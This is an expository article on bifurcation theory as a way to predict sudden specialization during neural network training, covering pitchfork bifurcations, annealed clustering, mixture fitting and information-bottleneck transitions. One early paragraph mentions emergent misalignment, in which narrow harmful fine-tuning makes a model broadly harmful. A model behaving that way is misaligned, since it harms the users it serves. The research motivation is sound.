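# Bifurcation theory as a predictor of abrupt specialization in neural network training

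## What a bifurcation is and what it would have to predict

Bifurcation theory is the mathematics of systems whose behaviour changes in kind when some quantity changes only a little. A plastic ruler pressed at both ends stays straight up to a certain load, then bows to one side just beyond it. An engineer can calculate that load in advance. The direction of the bow is harder to predict, because nothing in an ideal ruler distinguishes left from right.

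A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its examples. The overall loss tends to fall smoothly, but particular parts of a network can change suddenly. For example, induction heads, the components a language model uses to continue a repeated phrase, form within a short stretch of training. Bifurcation theory is an obvious candidate explanation for such changes, but predicting them would be a harder test of the theory than explaining them afterward.

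Safety researchers want such predictions because a hazardous ability might appear after a little more training. If it can, tests on a half-trained model give limited assurance about the finished one, as Barez, Wu and colleagues argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). The same worry applies to fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, where examples of one narrow kind of harmful behaviour can make the model broadly harmful (emergent misalignment).

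### One equation and a change of sign

The standard example has one variable, x, and one parameter, μ:

dx/dt = μx − x³

The left side is the rate at which x changes. A fixed point is a value of x where this rate is zero, so x stays there. It is stable if x returns to it after a small push. The *control parameter* μ is the quantity whose change causes the transition.

When μ = −1, the right side becomes −x(1 + x²), which is zero only at x = 0. The rate is negative when x is positive and positive when x is negative, so x returns to zero from every starting point. When μ = +1, the right side becomes x(1 − x)(1 + x), with fixed points at −1, 0 and +1. At x = 0.1 the rate is +0.099, so x moves away from zero. At x = 2 the rate is −6, so x moves back toward 1. Zero is now unstable, and there is a new stable point on each side of it. For any positive μ the stable points are at ±√μ, so they move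 away from zero continuously as μ increases. At μ = 0.01 they are only 0.1 from zero. This is the supercritical pitchfork bifurcation. The diagram of its fixed points against μ has a handle and three prongs, and the middle prong is unstable.

Replacing x by −x leaves the equation unchanged. Zero is therefore the *symmetric state*, and x is an *order parameter*, a number that is zero in the symmetric state and nonzero once the symmetry is broken. A system that leaves zero must end up at either a positive or a negative x, even though the equation is symmetric between the two.

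Flipping the sign of the cubic term gives dx/dt = μx + x³. For negative μ, zero is still stable, but only against small disturbances. There are two unstable states at ±√(−μ), and if x is pushed past either one, it never returns to zero. At μ = −0.25, for example, they are at ±0.5. As μ rises, the unstable states move toward zero. They reach it at μ = 0, where zero becomes unstable and the system has no stable state nearby. *Subcritical Pitchfork Bifurcation*, an online note by Team Ocean, adds a term, −x⁵, that stops x from growing indefinitely. With that term, the equation has stable states at ±1 when μ reaches zero, so a system that was at zero jumps to one of them. If μ is then lowered, the large stable states persist until μ = −1/4, and x falls back to zero only at that point. Physicists call this dependence on history hysteresis.

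They also have their own names for the two cases. In a *second-order* transition the order parameter grows continuously from zero, as in the supercritical pitchfork. In a *first-order* transition it jumps. The subcritical pitchfork doesn't match this second case exactly, and the difference affects predictions. The equation with the −x⁵ term describes motion downhill on the energy −μx²/2 − x⁴/4 + x⁶/6. The large states first exist at μ = −1/4, and their energy falls below that of x = 0 at μ = −3/16, but x = 0 remains stable until μ = 0. A theory based on the lowest-energy state correctly places the transition at μ = −3/16, even though an experimenter who starts at x = 0 and raises μ gently will see no jump until μ = 0.

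### From one variable to a loss

Gradient descent, the usual method of training, moves the weights against the slope of the loss. The pitchfork equation is gradient descent on the loss −μx²/2 + x⁴/4. The second derivative of this loss at zero is −μ, so zero is a local minimum when μ is negative and a local maximum when μ is positive. With many weights, the second derivatives form a matrix, the *Hessian*, and each of its eigenvalues gives the curvature along one direction. A single negative eigenvalue makes a state unstable, even if the loss curves steeply upward in every other direction. A *saddle* is a point where the slope is zero but the loss falls in at least one direction.

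This suggests finding the symmetric state, computing its Hessian, and looking for the parameter value at which the smallest eigenvalue passes through zero. However, a zero derivative is necessary for a bifurcation but not sufficient. *Bifurcations of equilibria in one-dimensional dynamical systems* (Venturi) gives the counterexample dx/dt = x³ + μ. The derivative with respect to x is zero at x = 0 and μ = 0, yet the equation has one fixed point both before and after μ passes through zero, and only its position changes. The eigenvalue also does not determine whether the change will be gradual or a jump, which depends on the cubic term and so on higher derivatives of the loss.

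### The symmetry in a network

A small network with two hidden units, the intermediate elements between input and output, computes a₁σ(w₁x) + a₂σ(w₂x), where σ is a fixed nonlinear function. Swapping the two units along with their weights doesn't change the sum. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) notes that the same is true in layers of any width. It is also true of attention heads, the parallel components of a transformer (the architecture of most language models) that determine which positions in a text to draw information from. An attention layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so permuting the heads only reorders the terms of a sum. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) writes this out.

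Two units with equal weights also have equal gradients, so they stay equal throughout training. A proof in *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2025) uses this fact. A layer whose units all start with the same weights would behave as though it had a single unit. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) explains that practitioners draw the initial weights at random for this reason. Practical networks therefore don't start exactly in the symmetric state, but they may start very close to it if the initial weights are small.

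The link to the pitchfork takes a few lines of algebra. Hold the output weights equal and write w₁ = m + d and w₂ = m − d, so that d measures how far the two units have parted. Exchanging the units turns d into −d and leaves the loss alone, so the loss can contain only even powers of d:

L = L₀ + ½hd² + cd⁴ + …

Gradient descent on this gives dd/dt = −hd − 4cd³, which is the pitchfork with μ = −h. When the curvature h turns negative, the units separate, continuously if c is positive and with a jump if c is negative. With three or more units, the exchanges no longer rule out odd powers, which can also produce jumps. *Specialization* requires more than a nonzero d, because the units must also align with different features of the data. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) found a regime in which two heads differ only because they fit different chance patterns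 in the sample.

A network leaves the symmetric state more readily if that state is a saddle of the loss than if it is a valley. When the slope of the loss is zero for a small network, duplicating its hidden units with suitable weights gives a larger network for which the slope is also zero. *Saddle Hierarchy in Dense Associative Memory* (2025) shows that this point is a saddle for one class of memory networks, which helps to explain why their units separate so quickly when data are plentiful. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) proposes a much broader and still unconfirmed hypothesis that learning in general consists of jumps from one symmetry to another.

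Exchanging units is an exact symmetry. Other symmetries, such as that between two equally common features, hold only roughly in real data, which makes the threshold less sharp. UC San Diego's *Bifurcations*, a course text, models this case by adding a small constant: dx/dt = h + μx − x³, where h is now a bias. The system then moves smoothly towards the favoured side without passing a critical value. The other stable state appears separately, together with an unstable one, in a saddle-node bifurcation. For h = 0.01, this happens at μ ≈ 0.09.

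### Control parameters, and why time is not one

Researchers use the term "control parameter" for quantities that behave quite differently. In clustering by annealing, temperature is a control parameter in the textbook sense, because the algorithm sets it directly and lets the clusters settle at each value. As the algorithm lowers the temperature, the clusters split at a critical value that can be computed from the data.

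Experimenters can also control regularization strength, the coefficient of a penalty on large weights. Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, studied its effect in networks without nonlinearities, using the size of the last layer's weights, b, as the order parameter. Under a strong penalty, the loss is lowest at b = 0, where the network outputs only zero. Their simplified loss for D hidden layers combines a penalty proportional to b² with an opposing signal term proportional to b to the power D + 1. With one hidden layer, both terms are quadratic, so their coefficients determine whether b = 0 is the minimum. The transition is second-order and occurs where the penalty equals the strength of the correlation between input and output. With two or more hidden layers, the signal term is weaker than the penalty near zero, so b = 0 remains a local minimum at any penalty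 strength. The transition is then first-order, and no formula for its location is known. In their experiments, the network with one hidden layer changed continuously at a penalty near 0.45, and the network with two jumped near 0.15.

The amount of data can play the same role if one trains a separate network for each dataset size and compares them. Catteau and colleagues use the *sample complexity*, the number of examples divided by the input dimension. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) instead study the Bayesian posterior, the probability distribution over weights given n examples. At certain values of n, most of the probability moves from one configuration to another. These transitions have an exact definition, which the sudden drops seen during training lack. Chen and colleagues only conjecture that a Bayesian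 transition underlies each drop.

Training time is the exception, because an abrupt change over time does not require a bifurcation. If dx/dt = x − x³, with μ fixed at 1, and x starts at 0.001, then x stays below 0.1 for the first 4.6 units of time and passes 0.9 about three units later. A plot of the loss shows a plateau and then an abrupt fall, although no parameter has changed and no bifurcation has occurred. The delay is the *escape time* from the saddle at x = 0, which was there from the beginning. It depends on the logarithm of the initial distance from the saddle, so starting a thousand times closer adds 6.9 units. In online learning, where every step uses a fresh example, the effects of time and data are also hard to separate because the two increase together, as Catteau and colleagues stress.

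Strictly, a learning network with fixed settings has no bifurcations, as Essex, Janson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network*. They instead freeze the weights at a moment t of training, study the network's activity with those weights, and repeat this for other moments. Time can then be treated as a parameter, but of the network with frozen weights rather than the learning network.

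### Bifurcations in a network's own activity

The dynamics of a recurrent network are distinct from the dynamics of its training. A recurrent network feeds its state back into itself, so it has dynamics even when its weights are fixed. Its state may settle to a fixed point, cycle, or grow without bound. The weights are the parameters of these dynamics, and training can move them across a bifurcation.

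Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, proved how two types of bifurcation affect the loss gradient in a class of recurrent networks built from linear pieces. In the first type, a stable state recedes to infinity and the gradient becomes infinite. In the second, a stable state collides with the border between two linear pieces and the gradient vanishes. They then trained two weights of a small network to reproduce a 16-step cycle, and the loss jumped whenever the weights crossed a computed bifurcation curve. The loss also jumped in a 272-parameter network trained on the membrane voltage of a rodent cortical neuron. That network imitated the cell quite well until a bifurcation of the first type sent its state towards minus infinity. In these jumps the loss rises, and the network loses what it had learned. With a suitable setting, a training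 method that mixes states inferred from the data into the network's own can provably rule out the first type of bifurcation.

Bifurcations also create stable states in the network that Essex and colleagues studied, a Hopfield network with 81 neurons and 3,240 distinct weights that stores each memory as a stable state. They showed it six random patterns in rotation while a Hebbian rule adjusted each weight according to the joint activity of the two neurons it connects. At first the only stable state was zero, with no memories. At t = 6.5 a pitchfork bifurcation made zero unstable and created two stable states. Saddle-node bifurcations added two more at about t = 22.9 and four at about t = 35.9. Others destroyed a pair near t = 509 and created a new one near t = 522. The first set of patterns led to four separate memories and a blend, while a second set of six with the same statistics led to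 six separate memories. The types of bifurcation were standard, but the researchers had to compute when each one occurred and what it changed by following the actual path of the weights.

### Three standards of prediction

A theory of abrupt specialization can make three separate predictions: that a transition will happen, when it will happen, and what the network will learn from it.

To predict that a transition will happen, it is enough to identify a symmetric state and show that it must give way to another somewhere in the relevant range. Predicting when it will happen also requires a number obtained before the event, such as a temperature, a penalty or a quantity of data. If the prediction is about training time, the number must be in training steps and include the time taken to escape the symmetric state, which depends on the initial weights as well as the Hessian.

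Predicting what the network will learn means predicting the direction in which its units separate. At the onset of a continuous transition, the eigenvector of the newly negative eigenvalue shows along which feature of the data they will separate. It does not determine which unit moves which way, but this hardly matters for interchangeable units, since both outcomes are the same function. A more serious limitation is that the eigenvector describes only the first small separation. Once the units are far apart, the higher-order terms of the loss dominate, and in a first-order transition the units are far apart as soon as the transition begins.

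## The first split in annealed clustering and mixture fitting

Clustering is the cleanest case for the theory because the critical value can be calculated exactly from the data. The task is to sort n data points into k groups and place a centre in each, so that points lie close to their centres. The usual algorithm, k-means, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. The result depends on where the centres started and is often poor.

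Deterministic annealing, a method from 1990, starts with all cluster centres at one point and lets them separate as a temperature falls. Rose (1998), in *Deterministic Annealing for Clustering, Compression, Classification, Regression, and Related Optimization Problems*, compared it with a k-means-type algorithm on data from six Gaussian (bell-shaped) groups. Of 25 k-means runs, 80 percent stopped at a mean squared error of 12.5, and the best reached 6.4. Annealing reached 5.7 whatever the starting point.

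### Soft assignments and cooling

Annealing replaces the all-or-nothing assignment of k-means with a probability. A point x belongs to centre μⱼ with probability

pⱼ(x) = exp(−|x − μⱼ|²/T) / Σₗ exp(−|x − μₗ|²/T)

where T is the temperature. Take a point whose squared distances to two centres are 1 and 9. At T = 20 it belongs to the nearer centre with probability 0.60, and at T = 2 with probability 0.98. As T approaches zero, the probabilities become the hard assignments of k-means.

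This formula comes from minimizing a *free energy*, F = D − TH, which Mavridis and Baras (2021), in *Online Deterministic Annealing for Classification and Clustering*, set out in the same form. D is the expected squared distance between points and centres, and H is the entropy of the assignments, a measure of how undecided they are. A high temperature rewards indecision, while a low one rewards short distances. For fixed centres, the probabilities above give the lowest possible F. Substituting them back, summing over the points and dropping a constant leaves a function of the centres alone:

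F = −T Σᵢ log Σⱼ exp(−|xᵢ − μⱼ|²/T)

The algorithm starts at a high T and alternates between computing the probabilities and moving each centre to the mean of all the points, weighted by their probability of belonging to it. When the centres have settled, it lowers T, usually by a constant factor, and continues from where they are. The method is called "deterministic" because, unlike simulated annealing, it has no random steps.

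At a very high temperature, each point is assigned to each centre with probability close to 1/k, so all the centres move to the mean of the data. This is the symmetric state. Like network units with equal weights, centres that coincide exactly can never separate, so Mavridis and Baras replace each centre with two slightly displaced copies at every new temperature. The copies merge again above the critical temperature and move apart below it.

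### The critical temperature

The gradient of F with respect to centre j is 2 Σᵢ pⱼ(xᵢ)(μⱼ − xᵢ). When every centre is at the data mean, the probabilities are all 1/k and this gradient is zero. The merged state is therefore a stationary point at any temperature, and its stability depends on the Hessian.

Differentiating the slope produces two terms. The first is the cost of moving a centre away from the mean of its points while the probabilities stay fixed. The second arises because the probabilities do not stay fixed: a centre that moves toward some points gains a larger share of them, and they pull it further in the same direction. At the merged state, the block of the Hessian for centres j and l is

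(2n/k) [δⱼₗ I − (2/T)(δⱼₗ − 1/k) C]

Here C is the covariance matrix of the data, I is the identity matrix, and δⱼₗ is 1 when j = l and 0 otherwise. The eigenvectors of C are the principal axes of the data, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance along its axis.

If all the centres shift by the same amount, the second term cancels and the curvature is 2n/k, which is positive. If their shifts add up to zero and lie along a principal axis with variance λ, the curvature is

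(2n/k)(1 − 2λ/T) = (2n/k)(1 − βλ), with β = 2/T

As T falls, this turns negative first for the largest variance, λ_max, so the critical temperature is T_c = 2λ_max, or equivalently β_c = 1/λ_max. *K-Means as the Zero-Temperature Limit of Normalized RBF Assignments* (Felix Arredondo, Ucan Puc and Astengo Nouguez, 2026) derives the same eigenvalues and proves that the merged state is a strict local minimum above T_c and not a minimum below it. This settles a point left open by Rose, who ignored the higher derivatives and so obtained only a necessary condition.

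The threshold is the same for any number of centres, k, but k affects how much of the outcome can be predicted from the Hessian. For each principal axis there are k − 1 independent ways to shift the centres so that the shifts add up to zero, and all of them become unstable together. With two centres there is only one way, and the centres move in opposite directions along the main axis. With five, the Hessian gives the axis but not how many centres go to each side.

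The same result also describes how a split develops from one round of the algorithm to the next. If two merged centres move apart by a small distance along a principal axis, the points on each side shift their probabilities toward the nearer centre, and the new weighted means are βλ times as far apart as before. The gap shrinks below β_c and grows above it. Growing a hundredfold takes about 463 rounds at 1 percent above β_c, 48 at 10 percent above, and 7 at twice β_c. Even when the critical temperature is known exactly, a split may therefore take many rounds to become visible.

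### Two groups and the opening of the gap

An example is one-dimensional data in two equal groups, centred at −3 and +3, each with a variance of 1. The group means contribute 9 to the total variance and the spread within the groups contributes 1, so λ_max = 10. The merged centres become unstable at T_c = 20, or β_c = 0.1. Once each group has its own centre, the next split depends on the variance within a group, so any extra centres separate only at about T = 2. Between these two temperatures, the algorithm finds two clusters, no matter how many extra centres it has.

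How far apart do the centres move just below T_c? For data symmetric about zero, one can look for a solution with centres at +m and −m. The squared distances from x to the two centres differ by 4mx, so the probability of belonging to the right-hand centre minus that of belonging to the left-hand one is tanh(βmx). This function rises from −1 to +1 and is nearly straight around zero. Each centre must equal the weighted mean of its points, which gives

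m = E[x tanh(βmx)]

where E is the average over the data. One solution is always m = 0. For small m, tanh(u) is close to u − u³/3, so the equation becomes

m ≈ βλm − β³m³E[x⁴]/3

Dividing by m and rearranging gives the other solutions:

m² ≈ 3(βλ − 1) / (β³E[x⁴])

There is no such solution below β_c. Above it, m grows from zero as the square root of the distance past the threshold, as in the supercritical pitchfork. There is also no second pair of solutions at larger m, because for positive m the right side of the exact equation becomes less steep as m increases. It can therefore cross the straight line m only once after zero, and only if it starts out steeper than the line, which means βλ > 1. Two centres placed symmetrically on symmetric data therefore always separate continuously. Felix Arredondo and colleagues plot this for 200 points in two groups around −2 and +2. Both centres stay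 at the mean until the critical temperature, then separate and approach the k-means solution as the temperature falls.

The split may not be continuous with three or more centres, or with unequal weights, because these can bring back the odd powers that allow a jump. The proof that the merged state is stable above T_c is only local. To prove that no other solution exists, Felix Arredondo and colleagues need a temperature above twice the squared diameter of the data. If the sample in the example runs from −5.5 to +5.5, that means T > 242, far above the critical value of 20.

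### Data without clusters

The derivation of T_c does not assume that the data contain groups. T_c depends on the data only through their covariance, which can be large with or without clusters. A single Gaussian with a variance of 10 therefore has the same critical temperature, 20, as the two groups at −3 and +3, and two merged centres will also split on it.

Any difference between the two datasets has to show up after the split. The formula for m² contains the fourth moment, E[x⁴], which is 138 for the two groups and 300 for the blob. The blob has more points far from the centre and also more in the middle, and its centres move apart more slowly. Solving the exact equation for m gives these positions:

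| Temperature | β | m for two groups | m for one blob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.8 | 0.101 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 18.2 | 0.11 | 1.4 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| near 0 | very large | 3.0 | 2.5 |

The blob's centres end up at −2.5 and +2.5, the means of its left and right halves, so someone who saw only the two centres might well report two clusters. Adding more centres would reveal the mistake. On the two groups, the extra centres stay merged until about T = 2, but on a single Gaussian the splitting has no comparable pause. Rose uses a result from the theory of data compression to explain that, with an unlimited supply of centres, the best arrangement for Gaussian data below T_c is a continuous spread of them. He saw a sign of this in another dataset, made up of six Gaussian groups of equal width. Annealing found the six groups one split at a time. When the temperature reached the level set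 by the groups' own variance, the number of centres "exploded", and a little later there were 19. *Cascade of Phase Transitions for Multi-Scale Clustering* (2020) also reports late splits in which the centres describe only fluctuations inside a real cluster.

The direction of the first split can also mislead. If the two groups have a second coordinate, unrelated to the first, with a Gaussian spread of variance 25, the critical temperature rises to 50 and the centres separate along the second axis, where there are no groups. The theory correctly predicts the split, its temperature and its direction, but the split does not distinguish the groups. Units of measurement matter for the same reason, because converting one coordinate from metres to centimetres multiplies its variance by 10,000 and may make the centres split along that coordinate first.

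### Mixture fitting and the factor of two

The same mathematics appears in fitting a Gaussian mixture, a standard statistical model in which each data point comes from one of k Gaussian components, but which one is unobserved. The usual fitting method is *expectation-maximization* (EM). The expectation step computes the probability that each component produced each point, and the maximization step re-estimates the components using these probabilities as weights.

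Suppose the components have equal weights and a fixed variance σ² in every direction, and only their means are unknown. A component's density at x is then proportional to exp(−|x − μⱼ|²/2σ²), and the expectation step gives exactly the probabilities used in annealing, with T = 2σ². The maximization step moves each mean to the weighted mean of the points. The free energy is −2σ² times the log-likelihood, apart from a constant. Annealing at each temperature is therefore an ordinary mixture fit with a different assumed width, and β = 2/T = 1/σ² is the precision of the components. At the critical point, the assumed variance of a component equals the largest variance of the data. One location suffices for all the components when they are wider than this, but when they are narrower it leaves some of the spread unexplained, and the fit improves if the means separate.

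Ueda and Nakano's journal paper *Deterministic annealing EM algorithm* (1998) presents a general version of EM that uses annealing. The method raises the joint probability of each point and component to a power β before normalizing, and increases β from near zero to 1, where it becomes ordinary EM. Their earlier conference paper, *Deterministic Annealing Variant of the EM Algorithm*, demonstrates the method on 100 points from two components with means −2 and 2, weights 0.3 and 0.7, and variance 1. The mixture's total variance is 1 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 16 = 4.36, so the merged state should become unstable at β = 1/4.36, or about 0.23, even though the weights are unequal.

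They do change what counts as a correct answer, because the two components are no longer interchangeable and each mean has to settle on its own group. From two different starting points, ordinary EM reached a local maximum with the components reversed, putting the first mean near 2 and the second near −1.7. Annealed EM avoided that maximum and reached −2.02 and 1.88 from both starting points.

Papers on annealing give critical temperatures that differ by a factor of two because they define temperature differently. *Multi-Resolution Online Deterministic Annealing* (Mavridis and Baras, 2022) extends the formula to a wider family of distance measures. In this version, the largest variance is multiplied by a second derivative that depends on the measure, and for squared distance this derivative is 2. Papers that divide the squared distance by 2σ² and treat σ² as the temperature have already included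 the 2 in their definition, so it does not appear in their formula.

| Source | Weight of a point at distance r | First split |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | exp(−r²/T) | T = 2λ_max |
| Felix Arredondo and colleagues | exp(−r²/2σ²) | σ² = λ_max |
| *Cascade of Phase Transitions for Multi-Scale Clustering* | exp(−r²/2σ²), with σ² as the temperature | σ² = λ_max |
| Ueda and Nakano, components of variance 1 | exp(−βr²/2) | β = 1/λ_max |

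Rose defines β as 1/T, so his critical β is 1/(2λ_max), half its value in the convention used here.

In most applications, EM estimates the width of the components along with their means. The merged state can then be unstable without any annealing. Suppose we add a second coordinate with variance 1 to the two groups at −3 and +3, so that the variances along the two axes are 10 and 1. If all the components sit at the mean and share one width in both directions, the best-fitting σ² is the average of the two variances, 5.5. This is below λ_max = 10, so βλ_max is about 1.8 and a small disturbance will separate the components. Yu, Chaomurilige and Yang (2018), in *On convergence and parameter selection of the EM and DA-EM algorithms*, proved that ordinary EM for Gaussian mixtures has this "self-annealing" property, which means it can avoid ending with every component at the centre of the data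 if it starts from equal probabilities with small random perturbations. They also derived a lower bound on the value of β at which annealed EM should start.

### Fixed data and a chosen temperature

The formula for T_c is exact for any finite dataset, including small or non-Gaussian ones, because the data stay fixed while the centres move and the experimenter controls the temperature. The experimenter can therefore compute λ_max before cooling begins and hold the temperature constant until the centres settle. The temperature schedule doesn't have to run in one direction. *Convergence of the EM Algorithm for Gaussian Mixtures with Unbalanced Mixing Coefficients* (2012) proposes a schedule that raises β above 1 to speed up the fit.

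Neither condition normally holds inside a neural network. A layer receives its input from earlier layers that are also learning, so the variance that sets the critical temperature changes during training. The system can therefore cross the critical point even at a fixed temperature. Felix Arredondo and colleagues observed this when training a network together with soft k-means centres at a fixed temperature. The network's representations contracted, which lowered their variance and with it the critical temperature, until the critical temperature fell below the fixed one. This crossing is the reverse of the one in annealing and leads to the side where merged centres are stable.

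Predicting such a crossing requires predicting the path of λ_max, which depends on everything else the network is learning. The variance may also change again during the escape time, before the split is large enough to see.

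## Later splits, jumps and the information bottleneck

The first critical temperature depends on the covariance of the whole dataset. After the first split, each group of coinciding centres has its own share of the points, and the critical temperature for splitting that group depends in the same way on the covariance of its share.

### A cascade of splits

Suppose that several centres coincide at a point μ and the others are elsewhere. Let Γ be the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance around μ, with each point weighted by its total probability of belonging to the merged centres. If the merged centres move apart by displacements that sum to zero, their combined share of each point does not change to first order. The curvature in that direction is proportional to 1 − βΓ, so the merged centres become unstable at T = 2Γ.

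This condition is exact, but Γ changes during cooling because the probabilities sharpen and the centres move. When the groups are far apart, Γ hardly changes between one split and the next, so the whole sequence can be calculated in advance. For example, four equal groups at −12, −8, 8 and 12, each with a variance of 1, have a total variance of 105, so the first split comes at T = 210. Each half then has a variance of 5 and splits at T = 10. Any spare centres inside a single group separate at about T = 2.

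Bonnaire, Decelle and Aghanim followed such a cascade in *Cascade of Phase Transitions for Multi-Scale Clustering*. They fitted 25 mixture components to five Gaussian clusters in a plane while lowering the components' common variance σ² (1/β in the convention used here). For each component they plotted the ratio Γ/σ². Merged components have the same ratio, so their curves coincide until they separate. For example, three sets of components shared a curve until σ² fell to about 9, when one set separated from the other two. Those two separated from each other later.

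A split occurs when the ratio reaches 1, and what the curve does next is informative. If the components divide between two real clusters, each then covers a smaller region and the ratio falls again. If they divide within a single cluster, the ratio continues past 1. The formula for the first split of two centres explains the difference. For one-dimensional symmetric data, let κ = E[x⁴]/λ² and let δ = βλ − 1 be the distance past the threshold. Just after the split, the ratio is

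βΓ ≈ 1 + δ(1 − 3/κ)

In the earlier example with two groups at −3 and +3, κ is 1.38, so the ratio falls and any spare centres stay merged. For a single Gaussian, κ is 3 and the ratio stays at 1 to first order, so spare centres remain on the verge of splitting again.

Bonnaire and colleagues estimated the next threshold during cooling by assigning every point to its most probable cluster and computing the largest eigenvalue of each cluster's covariance. This is approximate because the actual assignments are still soft. The method found all five clusters even with fewer than 30 percent of the points. On ten five-dimensional clusters arranged in three larger groups, it separated the three groups first and then the clusters inside them. All their datasets were artificial. One dataset, with points scattered along the branches of a tree and no separate clusters, produced no sharp splits.

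Following the cascade matters most when ordinary k-means settles on a poor solution. Felix Arredondo and colleagues found that k-means reached its best solution in at least 96 percent of runs on well-separated data. In one of the failed runs, k-means placed two centres in the same cluster, and annealing reduced the squared error by 98 percent.

### Which centres separate

The Hessian does not determine how several merged centres divide along the axis of a split, but symmetry narrows the possibilities. In *Symmetry breaking in soft clustering decoding of neural codes*, Parker, Dimitrov and Gedeon studied objectives that are a sum of identical terms, one for each class. They used these objectives to sort a neuron's responses into classes while preserving information about the stimuli that caused them.

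They proved that if M merged classes become unstable, there are solutions in which m of them separate from the other n, for every m and n that add up to M. The classes within each part remain identical. Four merged classes can therefore divide into one and three or into two and two. The theorem does not exclude a division into three parts, but the researchers knew of no example. Separating N identical classes completely takes at most N − 1 such splits, even if the problem has hundreds of dimensions.

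Symmetry does not determine which of these divisions is best. In their main example, with 52 stimuli, 52 responses and four clear blobs of probability, the best solutions separated one class at a time. But in squared-distance clustering, splitting four centres evenly between two equal groups gives a lower free energy than splitting them one and three.

Parker and colleagues also derived a number from the third and fourth derivatives of the objective, whose sign is meant to show whether a branch is supercritical (positive) or subcritical (negative). On the four-blob data it was 0.0006 for two classes, −0.0010 for three and −0.0391 for six. The data and the critical value of the annealing parameter, 1.0387, were the same each time, so allowing more classes was alone enough to turn a continuous split into a jump. The jump was hard to notice, however, because with four classes the separated solution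 first became stable at 1.0375, only about 0.1 percent before the uniform solution lost its stability.

### Skewed data and jumps

For squared-distance clustering, a short calculation shows how a third class can change the type of transition. Take one-dimensional data with mean zero and variance λ, and move k merged centres to positions u₁, …, uₖ that add up to zero. Expanding the free energy per data point gives

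F/n = constant + (1/k)[(1 − βλ) Σuⱼ² − (β²/3) E[x³] Σuⱼ³ + …]

The first term in the brackets gives the critical temperature. The second term is the third moment of the data, which measures skewness, times the sum of the cubed displacements. With two centres, the displacements are u and −u, so their cubes cancel. With three, the sum of cubes is 3u₁u₂u₃, which is zero only if one of the centres does not move.

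Close to the critical temperature, the first term almost vanishes and the cubic term dominates. On data with a long right tail, moving one centre far to the right and the other two a little to the left then lowers the free energy. A separated state with lower free energy exists before the merged state becomes unstable, so the centres jump when they leave the merged state.

The three data points −1, −1 and 2 are enough to show this. Their variance is 2 and their third moment is also 2, so the merged state becomes unstable at T = 4. Solving the equilibrium equations numerically for three centres gives a stable separated state at every temperature below about 4.10. During slow cooling, the centres stay at zero until T = 4, then jump to about 0.87, −0.42 and −0.42. If the temperature then rises, they don't merge until about 4.10. With two centres, the same points produce a continuous separation.

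The critical temperature therefore still predicts when the centres start to separate during slow cooling, but not how far they will move. If one-dimensional data are symmetric about their mean, the cubic term is zero and the fourth-order term determines whether the split is continuous. The split is continuous for any number of centres if κ is no greater than 3, its value for a Gaussian.

Parker and Gedeon (2004), in *Bifurcation structure of a class of SN-invariant constrained optimization problems*, state a theorem that contradicts this calculation. They claim that every split of merged classes in their family of problems, which includes annealed clustering, is pitchfork-like. Their proof uses permutation symmetry to remove the quadratic terms from the equations for the displacements. But those terms are the derivatives of the sum of cubes, which stays the same under every permutation, so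 symmetry cannot remove them. The three-point dataset is a counterexample. The conclusion does hold for two merged classes, and for more than two when the third-order term is zero.

Mavridis and Baras detect splits with displaced pairs of centres, which avoids the problem because at most two centres are then merged in one place.

### The information bottleneck

A similar calculation applies to neural networks trained with an adjustable trade-off. An encoder is a network that turns an input X into a representation Z, from which a second network predicts a label Y. The information bottleneck is an objective that rewards the encoder for discarding everything about the input that does not help to predict the label. Wu and Fischer (2020), in *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning*, write the quantity to be minimized as

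I(X;Z) − βI(Y;Z)

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Here β is the weight on prediction rather than a precision, but a higher β similarly favours finer distinctions.

When β is small, the best encoder ignores its input and gives every X the same distribution over Z. This is the symmetric state. As β rises, the state changes from a minimum to a saddle, and the encoder begins to distinguish some inputs from others. Wu and Fischer proved that this happens at

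β = 1/ρ²

where ρ is the largest correlation that any function of the input can have with any function of the label. Suppose that the input is a fair coin toss and the label reports it wrongly 20 percent of the time. Then ρ is 0.6 and the threshold is 2.78. With 10 percent errors it falls to 1.56, so the encoder learns cleaner distinctions at a lower β.

Later thresholds follow the same formula, except that ρ measures the correlation that remains among inputs with the same representation. This remaining correlation is the counterpart of Γ in clustering. The first threshold depends only on the data, but later ones also depend on what the encoder has already learned.

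Wu and Fischer's algorithm for finding the thresholds first trains one ordinary classifier to estimate the probability of each label for each input. It then alternates between computing the best representation at the current β and setting the next β to 1/ρ², until β stops changing. Wu and Fischer tested the predictions in three settings.

The first was a table of three inputs and three labels, small enough to solve directly. The predicted thresholds, 2.066 and 5.623, matched the observed ones. One input separated from the other two at the first threshold, and those two separated from each other at the second.

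The second test used images of the handwritten digits 0 to 3, with a different rate of wrong labels for each digit. Wu and Fischer trained a separate network at each β. The networks learned the digits in order of increasing label noise (2, 3, 0, 1), as the theory predicts. Two of the three thresholds the algorithm found closely matched the β values at which the networks began to recognize 3 and 0, but the networks learned 1 at a lower β than predicted.

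The last test used CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with about 20 percent of the labels wrong. The researchers trained 251 networks at values of β from 1 to 6. The algorithm predicted nine transitions, the most they expected for ten classes. It located the onset of learning accurately and predicted no transition between β = 1.21 and β = 1.61, where the measured information rose smoothly. It also placed some transitions where the curves had no obvious change, and seemed to miss several at higher β. Wu and Fischer suggest that it missed them because practical networks minimize an approximation to the bottleneck objective.

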